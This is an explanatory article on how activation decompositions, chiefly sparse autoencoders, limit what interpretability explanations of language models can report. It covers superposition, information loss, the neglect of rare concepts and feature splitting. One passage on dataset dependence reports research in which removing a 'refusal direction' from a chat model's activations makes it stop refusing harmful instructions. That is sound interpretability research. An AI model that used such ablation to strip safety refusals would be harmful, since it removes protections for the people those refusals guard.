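# How the choice of activation decomposition limits what explanations of a language model can report

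## What is an activation decomposition, and why can it limit an explanation?

An activation decomposition is a rule for writing a neural network's internal state as a combination of simpler parts. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, need such rules because a language model's raw internal state is a list of thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. They split the list into parts, look at what each part responds to, and describe the parts in words. A common tool for the splitting is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that rebuilds the internal state from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Descriptions of these entries cannot distinguish two internal states that the dictionary represents in the same way.

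### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Most current models are transformers, which process the text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. In Llama2-7B, which the interpretability benchmark *RAVEL* (2024) uses, each activation has 4,096 entries.

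The layers of a transformer mostly add things. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the step from one layer to the next in simplified form:

r_next = r + Attention(r) + MLP(r)

Here r is the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention brings in information from other token positions, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Whatever an early layer writes stays in r until a later layer cancels it, and later layers can read any direction in r, even one along which r is small.

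### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious decomposition takes each number in the activation separately. Inside an MLP, each number is the activation of one neuron, and some neurons have a clear meaning. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, describes neurons that detect French text. Switching off one such neuron raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion, so even a neuron with a clear meaning may contribute little to a larger model's predictions. Many other neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that the same neuron fires for unrelated things, such as city names, date formats and bits of program code.

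Part of the problem is the choice of axes. Suppose a model stores two properties along perpendicular directions, one per neuron. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes every neuron respond to both properties, but loses no information, since rotating back restores the original. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect the axes to line up with anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows this with word embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens. Applying a random invertible linear map to these vectors and undoing it in the weights that follow gives an identical model with completely different coordinates.

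A rotation is easy to undo. The harder problem is superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the model itself represents, whether or not any method has found it. The usual assumption is that each feature i has a direction w_i, and that an activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength x_i with which its feature is present. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. But the number of directions that are *almost* perpendicular grows exponentially with n, so a model can pack in far more features if it puts up with some interference. Reading the activation along w_i then gives

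x_i + (the sum over all other features j of ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ x_j)

where ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ measures the overlap between two directions. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, nearly all the terms in the sum are zero and the reading is close to right.

Elhage and colleagues observed this in small networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

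Shi and colleagues work through an even smaller case, in which two features share a single number. The activation is h = f₁ − f₂, where each f is 1 or 0, so a positive number means the first feature is present and a negative number means the second is. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the activation is 0, as it is when neither is present. If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently, that happens on one input in ten thousand. No decomposition could recover the distinction on that input, because the activation doesn't contain it. The losses that matter for explanations are distinctions that the activation does contain but the decomposition drops.

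It is less certain that real language models do the same. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which results from their toy networks generalise. Later work on trained language models found neurons that respond to many unrelated word sequences, and sums of a few neurons' activations that identify one compound word almost perfectly. Superposition predicts both findings, but the study did not try to show that there are more features than neurons. Superposition is a working hypothesis with decent support, and the case for using sparse autoencoders depends mostly on it being true.

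### The sparse autoencoder

If there are more features than dimensions, a decomposition needs more parts than dimensions too. That rules out principal component analysis, the standard statistical method of finding the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, since it returns at most n directions for n-dimensional data. An SAE gets round this by learning a much larger dictionary and using only a little of it at a time. It has two steps:

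z = f(W_e h + b_e)  (encoder)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d  (decoder)

The activation h has n entries. The code z has K entries, where K is the dictionary's width and is much larger than n. Each entry z_i is the activity of one dictionary unit on this activation, and the i-th column of the matrix W_d is that unit's direction. W_e and b_e determine how strongly each unit responds, b_d is a constant offset, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation.

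The function f silences units by setting their values to zero. Early dictionaries used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest values and zeroes the rest. JumpReLU zeroes a unit's value when it falls below a threshold learned for that unit. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google's open collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, uses JumpReLU.

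To train an SAE, researchers freeze the language model, run a large amount of text through it, collect the activations, and adjust the two matrices and two offsets to make this as small as possible on average:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · S(z)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error, which is the activation minus its rebuilt version. The second term penalises activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In Zhao's version, S(z) is the sum of the activities, written ‖z‖₁. As a known side effect, this penalty also favours smaller activities, so the rebuilt activation is too weak even when the right units are active. McDougall and colleagues start from the number of active units, ‖z‖₀, and in practice penalise the squared difference between that number and a target.

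The sparsity term helps make it possible for the units to mean something. Zhao explains that without it, one could rotate a dense code into another dense code that rebuilds the activations just as well, with no reason to prefer either set of units. Sparsity removes much of that freedom, but not all. If two features always appear together in the training text, minimizing the loss does not reliably separate them.

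It is worth looking at what the loss leaves out. Neither term mentions concepts or words. Neither mentions what the model goes on to do with the activation. A direction earns a place in the dictionary by accounting for squared length at an acceptable price in active units, and that is all. (There are variants that also penalise changes in the model's output, and McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their dictionaries this way.)

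Researchers usually describe a trained dictionary with two numbers. The sparsity level, L0, is the average number of units active for each activation. The *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries for single layers have from about 16,000 to a million units, with L0 targets from 10 to 150. With 16,000 units and an L0 of 100, about one unit in 160 is active at a time. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the average squared reconstruction error divided by the average squared error from always guessing the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the dictionary does no better than guessing the average.

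FVU measures how closely the reconstruction matches the activation, but not whether the missing part affects the model. McDougall and colleagues therefore also replace the real activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model then predicts text. *RAVEL* notes that the activation can be recovered from the code only if the reconstruction loss is exactly zero. Its SAEs have four times as many units as the activations have dimensions (16,384 versus 4,096), but only a handful of units are active at once, so most activations have no exact code.

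Units can still be an improvement on neurons. Shi and colleagues cite experiments on subject-verb agreement in a small model, where about 100 units accounted for most of the model's behaviour on the task, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

### From activation to explanation

An SAE produces numbers, so someone still has to supply the words. The usual pipeline runs like this:

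1. Run a text through the model and record the activation at one layer and one token.
2. Encode it and list the active units.
3. Look up a label for each active unit.
4. Combine the labels into an account of what the model is representing.

The labels in step 3 come from a separate process, done once for the whole dictionary. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, describe a typical method. They ran 1.7 million sentences through the small model SmolLM2 and, for each of 36,864 units, kept the 16 contexts in which the unit was most active. They marked the token on which it fired and asked GPT5-mini for a short description of what the contexts had in common. One unit was labelled as command words in software instructions, above all "click". Another unit's label is closer to a list than a single concept, covering file extensions, abbreviations and the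 words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal".

McDougall and colleagues check a label by giving it to a model with a shuffled set of texts and asking which texts make the unit fire. This tests whether the label fits the unit, but it can't show whether the units together fit the activation.

A stricter test would rebuild the activation from the labels alone. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) tried this on the small model GPT-2. It predicted each unit's activity from its explanation, decoded the predicted activities, put the result back into the model and measured how much the model's predictions got worse. The explanations were automatically extracted token patterns, not sentences. They captured more of the model than a table of which word tends to follow which. That is a weak baseline, but the method is the right kind because it counts everything lost at any step against the explanation.

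### The limit

The pipeline has a ceiling, and one can state it exactly. Let Y be any property that an explanation ought to reveal, such as whether the model is about to refuse a request. Let E be the explanation, and suppose that the explainer (a person, a procedure or another model) sees only the unit activities z. Then:

- Two activations with the same z get the same explanation. If the explainer picks its words partly at random, they get the same odds of each explanation.
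- The explanation carries no more information about Y than z does, and z carries no more than h:

I(Y; E) ≤ I(Y; z) ≤ I(Y; h)

I(Y; E) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that E provides about Y. The two inequalities are instances of the data-processing inequality, the basic theorem of information theory that processing a signal can't add information about its source. They hold even if the explainer knows everything about language models in general, because it brings the same knowledge to both activations.

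Reading labels instead of exact activities adds another processing step, which can lose more information. If the dictionary rebuilt every activation perfectly, we could compute h from z, so the second inequality would become an equality and all the loss would happen in the labelling.

The theorem does not establish how much information is lost. A dictionary might drop only noise. A three-dimensional example shows why a small reconstruction error does not guarantee this.

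Take a dictionary with two units, one along the first axis and one along the second, with ReLU and no offsets. Consider two activations:

- h = (3, 0, 0.5)
- h′ = (3, 0, −0.5)

Both activations have the code z = (3, 0), and the dictionary reconstructs both as (3, 0, 0). Suppose the next layer makes the model output "yes" if the third coordinate is positive and "no" if it is negative. The two activations then lead to opposite outputs, but no explanation built on z can distinguish them. If they are equally common, h contains one bit of information about the output, all of which is lost in z.

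The usual score still looks excellent. The squared error is 0.5² = 0.25 and the squared length of the activation is 9.25, so the dictionary misses 2.7% of it. FVU, which divides the error by the variance of the data, would be a bit higher, at about 5% if the first two coordinates are each 0 half of the time and 3 the other half.

Training wouldn't necessarily fix this. Suppose the sparsity term adds λ to the loss for each active unit. A unit for the third axis alone reduces squared error by 0.25 whenever it fires, so it lowers the loss only if λ is below 0.25. The unit on the first axis reduces squared error by 9. If λ is between 0.25 and 9, the loss is lower when the dictionary keeps the first axis and leaves out the third. A wider dictionary could preserve the distinction with one unit along (3, 0, 0.5) and another along (3, 0, −0.5), each of which reconstructs its activation perfectly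 on its own. This replaces one broad unit with two narrow ones, which is a case of feature splitting. Codes can also mislead in other ways, such as absorption, where a general unit doesn't fire on cases that a more specific unit covers. The two-unit dictionary has neither problem, and both of its units are accurate, but its code still omits the answer.

In this contrived example, only the least conspicuous coordinate affects the result, but small components can also matter a lot in real models. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues that divided the vector for a concept into a small component, holding a median of 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, and a large remainder. Replacing the small component with that of a second concept put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was replaced instead. The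 experiment didn't test whether an SAE would have dropped the small component, so it shows only that size is a poor guide to importance.

### What changes if the explainer sees the prompt

Explainers are often given the prompt as well as the active units. The upper bound on the information an explanation can carry about Y then rises to I(Y; z, prompt). This bound may not limit the explanation at all, because for a given model the prompt determines the activation. An explainer given the prompt can therefore correctly report things that z leaves out.

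An explanation can still be correct about something the code omits, because the explainer can guess it from the prompt. Suppose the third coordinate in the example encodes whether the model treats a statement as true, and the prompt is "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The explainer receives the prompt and the code (3, 0) and writes that the model treats the statement as true. This is probably correct, since most models get this fact right. But if this particular model gets it wrong and the third coordinate is −0.5, the explainer writes the same thing, because its inputs are the same. One can check for this by holding the prompt and the code fixed, changing the rest of the activation, and seeing whether the explanation could change. If it couldn't, the explanation is no evidence about that part of the activation, however often it is correct.

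This problem has already appeared in methods that skip the dictionary and have a language model describe activations in free text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested one such method on six sets of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. With access to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored 0.64 on average. The same model without training to describe activations, given only the prompt and the question, also scored 0.64. On Ministral 8B, the text-only version did better, scoring 0.68 against 0.61. A right answer to such a question therefore can't show that the method got it from the activation, although these scores don't prove that it came from somewhere else.

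### The main choices

The same inequalities hold when z is any summary of the activation, not only one from an SAE. A complete list of neurons or principal components loses no information, because it is the activation itself in the same or different coordinates. But nobody can read the complete list, and information is lost when someone keeps only the readable parts.

Some methods also differ in what they target. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one property chosen in advance. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, so its units describe a step of computation. Weight decomposition splits the model's trained weights instead of its activations. The largest attempt that Shi and colleagues discuss split a four-layer language model of about 67 million parameters into 38,912 simple components. That model is much smaller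 than the ones people actually use.

| Decomposition | What it can state | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | How active each neuron is | That features line up with single neurons |
| Principal components | Where the activation lies along the directions of greatest variation | That large variation marks what matters, and that there are no more features than dimensions |
| Probes | Whether a property named in advance is readable from the activation | That someone thought to name the property; being readable doesn't mean the model uses it |
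| Sparse autoencoders | Which of many learned units are active, and how strongly | That features are single directions, few of them active at once, and that the reconstruction error is unimportant |
| Transcoders | Which learned units stand in for one MLP's computation | That the substitute computes its result the way the MLP does |
| Decomposition of weights | Which components of the weights a given input needs | That the model's mechanisms add up to its weights, with few in use at a time |
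| Free text | Anything the describing model can put into words | That the words come from the activation and not from the prompt or the describer's own knowledge |

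## Which concepts get a unit of their own?

An SAE of fixed width mostly has units for concepts that are common in its training text and make up a large part of the activations, and it usually has none for rare concepts. This follows from the training loss, and tests on real and artificial data mostly agree with it. The training text and the encoder's design also affect which concepts get units.

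### Frequency and size

In the example with the two-unit dictionary, the third axis got no unit because it was short. Being rare has a similar effect, because training minimises the *average* loss over many activations. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give a simple derivation. Suppose feature i is present in a share p_i of activations, always with strength 1. Without a unit, it adds 1 to the loss whenever it is present. With a unit, the reconstruction is perfect and only the sparsity penalty λ remains. The unit therefore lowers the average loss by

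p_i (1 − λ)

With N units available, the average loss is lowest when the N most frequent features get one each.

Features also differ in strength. If feature i has strength a_i and each active unit adds a penalty of λ to the loss, then by the same reasoning, giving the feature its own unit lowers the expected loss by p_i (a_i² − λ). With λ = 0.1, a feature that is 100 times rarer than a feature of strength 1 has to be about 9.5 times as strong to lower the loss by the same amount.

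The derivation assumes that each unit serves one feature and that features are perpendicular. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption violates the first assumption and superposition violates the second, so the result is only a first approximation.

Rare features are also slow to learn, so one can go unlearned even when the dictionary has room for it. Training adjusts the dictionary in small steps, each based on an average over a batch of activations. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that for an isolated feature, the average step shrinks in proportion to the feature's frequency. Suppose there are 16,384 features and the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, roughly as word frequencies do (Zipf's law). Under plain gradient descent, the slowest part of the dictionary then takes at least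 16,384 times as long to learn as the fastest. In a simplified analysis of Adam, an optimiser that many SAE projects use, the ratio is still at least 128.

### Coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) measured coverage in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. Each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance with, on average, fewer than 300 units active per token. Many units in the wider SAEs were dead, meaning they never fired over ten million tokens.

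| Width | Dead units | Live units (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The team then took 100 to 200 one-word concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and looked for a unit for each. Elements that appeared often in the training text almost always had a unit, while those that appeared rarely did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept's chance of having a unit passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live units. When the team rescaled frequency by the number of live units, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion live units.

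The largest dictionary still had big gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found units for only about 60% of the boroughs. They had no estimate of the total number of features, but thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short, and that finding all the features in all layers with current methods would take much more compute than training the model had taken.

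A concept without its own unit may still be identifiable from other units. Units for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, if the explainer combines them. Because the SAEs were trained on text very similar to the model's own training data, it is unclear whether a rare concept lacks a unit because it seldom appeared in the SAE's training data or because the model represents it poorly.

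### How many examples does a rare concept get?

The calculations below help distinguish a shortage of units from a shortage of examples. They are illustrations, not measurements, but they use three real training budgets: 400 million tokens, typical of a small research project, and the 4 and 8 billion tokens that, according to Vafaii and colleagues, were used to train dictionaries from Gemma Scope, the predecessor of *Gemma Scope 2*. Each occurrence of the concept counts as one token. The last column applies the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet.

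| Frequency of the concept | Examples in 400 million tokens | In 4 billion | In 8 billion | Live units for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | about 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 40 | 400 | 800 | about 10 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.4 | 4 | 8 | about 1 billion |

In 8 billion tokens, a one-in-ten-million concept appears 800 times. That may well be enough to learn from, but by the rule, the concept would need about 19 times as many live units as a dictionary of 524,288 units could have. The one-in-a-billion concept appears only eight times, so it lacks both the examples and the units. If a unit took 1,000 examples to learn (an illustrative number), this concept would need a trillion tokens. The rule comes from simple nouns in one model, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

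An SAE may not learn a dedicated unit for a rare concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched SAE units from image models to labelled attributes of birds. Purple underparts appear in very few of the photographs, and none of the four images retrieved for that attribute showed it. The study attributes this to the SAE having too few examples to learn a dedicated unit.

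### Tests with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of Claude 3 Sonnet, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations built from features they choose. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs 3,200 units and a target of 20 active at once, so in principle every feature could have its own unit. In the more realistic version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 316,000 to 1 in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

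The TopK design recovered 43% of the features. JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which keeps the largest activities across a whole batch instead of for each activation) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing width) recovered only 7 to 9%. All four designs found almost exclusively the most frequent features. Each explained about 71% of the variance, a figure that gives little indication that most of the features were missing.

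Frequency explains only part of this. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka still found almost none of them, with BatchTopK recovering 3 out of 3,200. TopK shows the effect of frequency more clearly, since it recovered 99.9% of the features when they were equally common and 43% when they weren't.

In this test, explained variance is a poor measure of how many features an SAE has found. The most common 43% of features account for nearly 99% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE could miss the other 57% and lose very little explained variance.

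Better training can recover some of the rare features. Vafaii and colleagues designed a method, BeFOND, whose learning rule approximately cancels the effect of a feature's frequency on the size of each learning step. BeFOND also uses several rounds to work out which units are active, so that units with overlapping directions can suppress each other. They tested it on a benchmark from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), with 16,384 artificial features and one unit available for each. BeFOND detected the rarest quarter of the features better than any of the standard designs they compared it with. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound because its features are simple directions by construction. A design that fails on it will probably fail on a real model too, but success on it is much weaker evidence about how a design will perform on a real model.

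### The training text sets the vocabulary

If frequency decides which concepts get units, then changing the text used to train the decomposition should change the units, even for the same model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested this on refusal, a concept that matters for safety. Arditi and colleagues had earlier identified a "refusal direction" in chat models by subtracting the average activation at the end of harmless instructions from the average at the end of harmful ones. Removing this direction from a model's activations makes the model much less likely to refuse.

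Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Each SAE had 32,768 units and trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. They trained one on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. They put both datasets into the model's chat format, so formatting alone can't explain any difference between the SAEs.

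| Training text | Variance explained on chat text | Variance explained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81% | 74% |
| Pile | 75% | 81% |

Each SAE does better on its own kind of text, but only by about six percentage points. The gap is much larger for refusal. It takes more than 32 units from the Pile SAE, combined as well as possible, to approximate the refusal direction better than the best single unit from the chat SAE.

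The units in the two SAEs also fire on different text. The two that contributed most in the chat SAE fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The top two in the Pile SAE fired at the ends of the assistant's replies and on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile unit closest to the refusal direction fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Someone reading the Pile SAE's units could tell that a prompt mentions something harmful, but would have a hard time telling whether the model is about to refuse, since a history question can mention bombs too.

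To check that the units affect behaviour, the team removed the direction of each SAE's best-matching unit from the model while it answered 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat SAE's direction prevented refusals better than removing the Pile SAE's, and slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself.

They also trained SAEs on the base model, which is Qwen before its chat training. A base-model SAE trained on chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than a chat-model SAE trained on the Pile. This helps with the question the Claude study left open, because it shows that the SAE's training text matters a lot even when the model stays the same. The evidence is still thin because the study used one small model, one SAE design and one SAE for each combination. The team suggests a wider Pile SAE might also have found a refusal unit, but did not train one.

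### Specialised dictionaries

One way to try to get a unit for a rare concept is to train the SAE on text where that concept is common. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a small sample from a subject, retrieve similar passages from a large general corpus, and continue training an existing SAE on them. For physics, they used a sample of 9,200 tokens to retrieve 13.9 million. The resulting SAE's units covered more of the rare tokens in physics papers than the units of an SAE that had continued training on general text.

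The specialised SAE also helped with a practical task. A classifier had learned to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender. Deleting the units that carried gender information reduces this problem, and doing so with the specialised SAE raised accuracy by 12.5% on the group the classifier handled worst.

Some of their experiments also changed the loss. Instead of the plain average over a batch of N activations, they used a "tilted" one:

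(1/t) · log( (1/N) · Σ exp(t · L_i) )

Here L_i is the loss on activation i, and a large t makes the worst cases dominate. If 99 activations have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10, the plain average is 1.09, but the tilted loss with t = 5 is about 9.1. Lowering the tilted loss then mainly requires lowering the loss on that one activation. Muhamed and colleagues report that the tilted loss covers more rare concepts but gives less fine-grained control over each one. Going over the initial sample many times improved results on similar text but worsened them on physics text in another format.

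O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, went further and trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical text alone. These SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope dictionaries and left less simple structure in the error. Their units were also more specific. The medical SAE had units for infectious mononucleosis and for taste sensations, whereas the Gemma Scope units that the paper lists for medical text included ones for the word "often" and for forms of "get". Some of the gain may have little to do with medicine, though, because about 94% of the training examples are multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and an SAE can reduce its error a lot by learning what an exam question looks like.

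O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the field may need to give up on general-purpose SAEs. That seems too strong, because their main comparison covers only medical text, and a specialised dictionary probably does worse elsewhere, as the chat SAE did on the Pile. More importantly, someone has to pick the domain. The advantage of an SAE over a probe is that nobody needs to name the property in advance, and choosing the training text to suit a suspected concept gives up part of that advantage. Specialising works well for refusal, which everyone knows to look for, but is much less help to an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model.

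### The shape a concept has to have

A concept can be common in the training text and still not get a clean unit, because each type of encoder can only pick out regions of certain shapes. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out these shapes for the usual designs.

A ReLU or JumpReLU unit compares one weighted sum with a threshold, so it fires everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Such a unit suits concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. It cannot isolate the middle of three concepts that lie along the same direction at strengths 1, 2 and 3, because a unit that fires at 2 must also fire at 1 or 3. The exact activation of a unit along this direction would still distinguish all three, so the code has not necessarily lost information, but a label such as "fires on these texts" loses the distinction.

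TopK keeps only a fixed number of the most active units, so each unit fires in a wedge of directions. This suits concepts that differ in angle and each need about the same number of units. If TopK allows 8 active units and a concept varies along 20 independent directions, the reconstruction will be poor.

Hindupur and colleagues confirmed both problems on artificial clusters of points. ReLU and JumpReLU had no unit that responded selectively to a cluster that a flat boundary couldn't separate, and TopK's error was high on clusters with more dimensions than it had active units. They found similar failures in a small transformer trained on formal languages and in an image model, DINOv2. They did not test a large language model, so it remains unclear how many concepts would be lost this way in such a model.

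Their own design, SpaDE, makes each unit respond to the distance from a learned point and lets the number of active units vary. It handled both kinds of cluster, but it also makes assumptions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) notes more generally that a dictionary can treat concepts as directions or as points, and that this choice determines what counts as recovering a concept.

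Vafaii and colleagues prove that when two features' directions partly overlap, no function of a single weighted sum can give the exact probability that one of them is present. ReLU and JumpReLU units compute such functions, but TopK units don't, because whether one fires depends on all the others. This may partly explain why TopK did so much better in the artificial test, although Korznikov and colleagues attribute the result to its strict limit on the number of active units.

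### What width alone can buy

Evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that a dictionary needs roughly twice as many live units to have an even chance of including a unit for a concept half as frequent. Its width has to grow even more, since the widest dictionary was 32 times as wide as the narrowest but had only about 12 times as many live units.

Too many of the live units might also go to the same feature. Some features are manifolds, which are curved families of values, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as they added dozens of units, each covering a shorter arc. If a common feature can keep absorbing units like this, an SAE may reach its lowest loss by covering that feature more finely and leaving rare features out. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million units covered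 only 3 million features.

The number of features a decomposition finds can grow more slowly than its number of units, N, depending on two rates. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a single feature falls as n^−β when n units cover it. If β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, which are within the range of rough estimates, ten times as many units find about five times as many features.

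There is good reason to doubt that real SAEs behave this badly. The value of β comes from hollow spheres, where every point has the same strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength vary, which is more realistic, extra units stopped helping the SAEs after about two per dimension. Gemma Scope dictionaries also contain few of the near-duplicate directions that fine covering would produce. The paper leaves open whether real SAEs have this problem.

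Results on a real model suggest that standard SAEs gain little from width on common benchmarks. Vafaii and colleagues trained several designs on Gemma 2 2B at widths from 16,384 to 524,288, and measured how well the best single unit performed on each of 113 classification tasks. Over this 32-fold increase, average accuracy rose by about 0.6 percentage points for BatchTopK and Matryoshka, and by 1.8 points for BeFOND, from 77.1% to 78.9%. An average over 113 tasks could hide larger gains on rare concepts, and BeFOND uses more computation per token. But since BeFOND got more out of the same number of units, some of what standard dictionaries miss comes from how researchers train them.

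## Why does one concept appear as many units, and are any of them the model's own?

One concept often appears as several units because narrow units can lower the dictionary's training loss, even when the model makes no finer distinction. Nobody has shown that a whole dictionary matches the features a model uses. Some units reappear nearly every time researchers retrain a dictionary, and those are the best candidates for features the model uses.

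### Feature splitting

In feature splitting, several narrow units replace one broad unit as the dictionary grows. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate this with a punctuation unit that splits into units for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite a real case. A unit that fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as plain characters, split in a larger dictionary into three units, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

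The model may represent the finer categories, which the narrower dictionary was too coarse to show. Or the model may have one feature, which the wider dictionary splits only because doing so lowers its training loss. Both explanations can be partly right. A language model surely distinguishes commas from full stops, since different words tend to follow them. But a later layer might use a single punctuation feature, and someone reading the three units would not find it.

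Here only the labelling loses anything. A firing comma unit implies a punctuation mark, but its label reads only "comma".

### Two clusters and a thousand units

Splitting can happen when there is nothing finer to find. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, demonstrate this with artificial activations in 100 dimensions. For each activation, they flip a fair coin to choose between

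h = μ + noise  and  h = −μ + noise

where μ is a fixed vector of length 2 and the noise is an independent standard normal number in each dimension. The data form two round clusters, which one can tell apart more than 95% of the time. The obvious dictionary has two units, one along μ and one along −μ, and SAEs with only two units do learn roughly this for a suitable sparsity penalty.

The competing dictionary has 1,000 random units. Its encoder directions are random draws from a scaled-down copy of the same two clusters, its decoder directions are the same vectors rescaled to length 1, and all the units share one threshold. Makelov and colleagues estimated each dictionary's loss, which is the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty. The random dictionary had the lower loss at every penalty strength up to about 7, beyond which the best two-unit dictionary fires on fewer than 2% of activations.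 The estimate assumes unlimited data, so more data would not change this result. When the team trained wide SAEs on these clusters, those also ended up with many active units.

The noise explains why. The squared length of an activation averages 104, of which μ contributes 4 and the noise 100. Two units along a single line cannot reconstruct noise in the other 99 dimensions, so they leave an average squared error of at least 99. With 1,000 random units, a few will by chance point in roughly the same direction as any given activation, and they remove some of that error.

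Splitting alone therefore isn't evidence of finer structure. The constructed data has only two categories, but the growing number of units in a wider dictionary could suggest hundreds. To show finer structure, one would need a result that wouldn't be expected without it, such as the comma unit and the full-stop unit having different effects on what the model does. The construction shows only that splitting can occur without finer structure. Noise makes up 96% of its variance, and it doesn't show how often splitting in real models has the same cause.

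A suspicious case comes from GPT-2 continuing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model needs to track, among other things, whether the right name came first or second. SAEs trained on activations from this task split that two-way distinction into ten or more units. Each unit fired on a small set of prompts with no clear meaning in common, and the sets barely overlapped.

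Dictionaries trained with other seeds or data produced similar units more often than expected by chance, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation. Makelov and colleagues also caution that the splitting may not be a failure, because the best sparse description of the activations may not include the two-valued property. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that the split units play different roles in the model.

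### Combinations

The sparsity penalty can also produce units for combinations of features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one unit per colour and one per shape has six units and uses two of them for a blue square, while a dictionary with one unit per combination has nine and uses only one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of strength 1, both dictionaries can reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the combined unit reduces the sum of the activities from 2 to about 1.4. The loss is therefore lower with a "blue square" unit, even if colour and shape are independent. Four properties with ten values each take 40 separate units or 10,000 combined ones, so combined units probably appear mostly in wide dictionaries.

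It can also take several units firing together to pick out one concept. For example, if three concepts lie along one direction at strengths 1, 2 and 3, it takes two ReLU units to isolate the middle one. One unit fires above 1.5 and the other, pointing the opposite way, fires below 2.5, so only the middle concept activates both.

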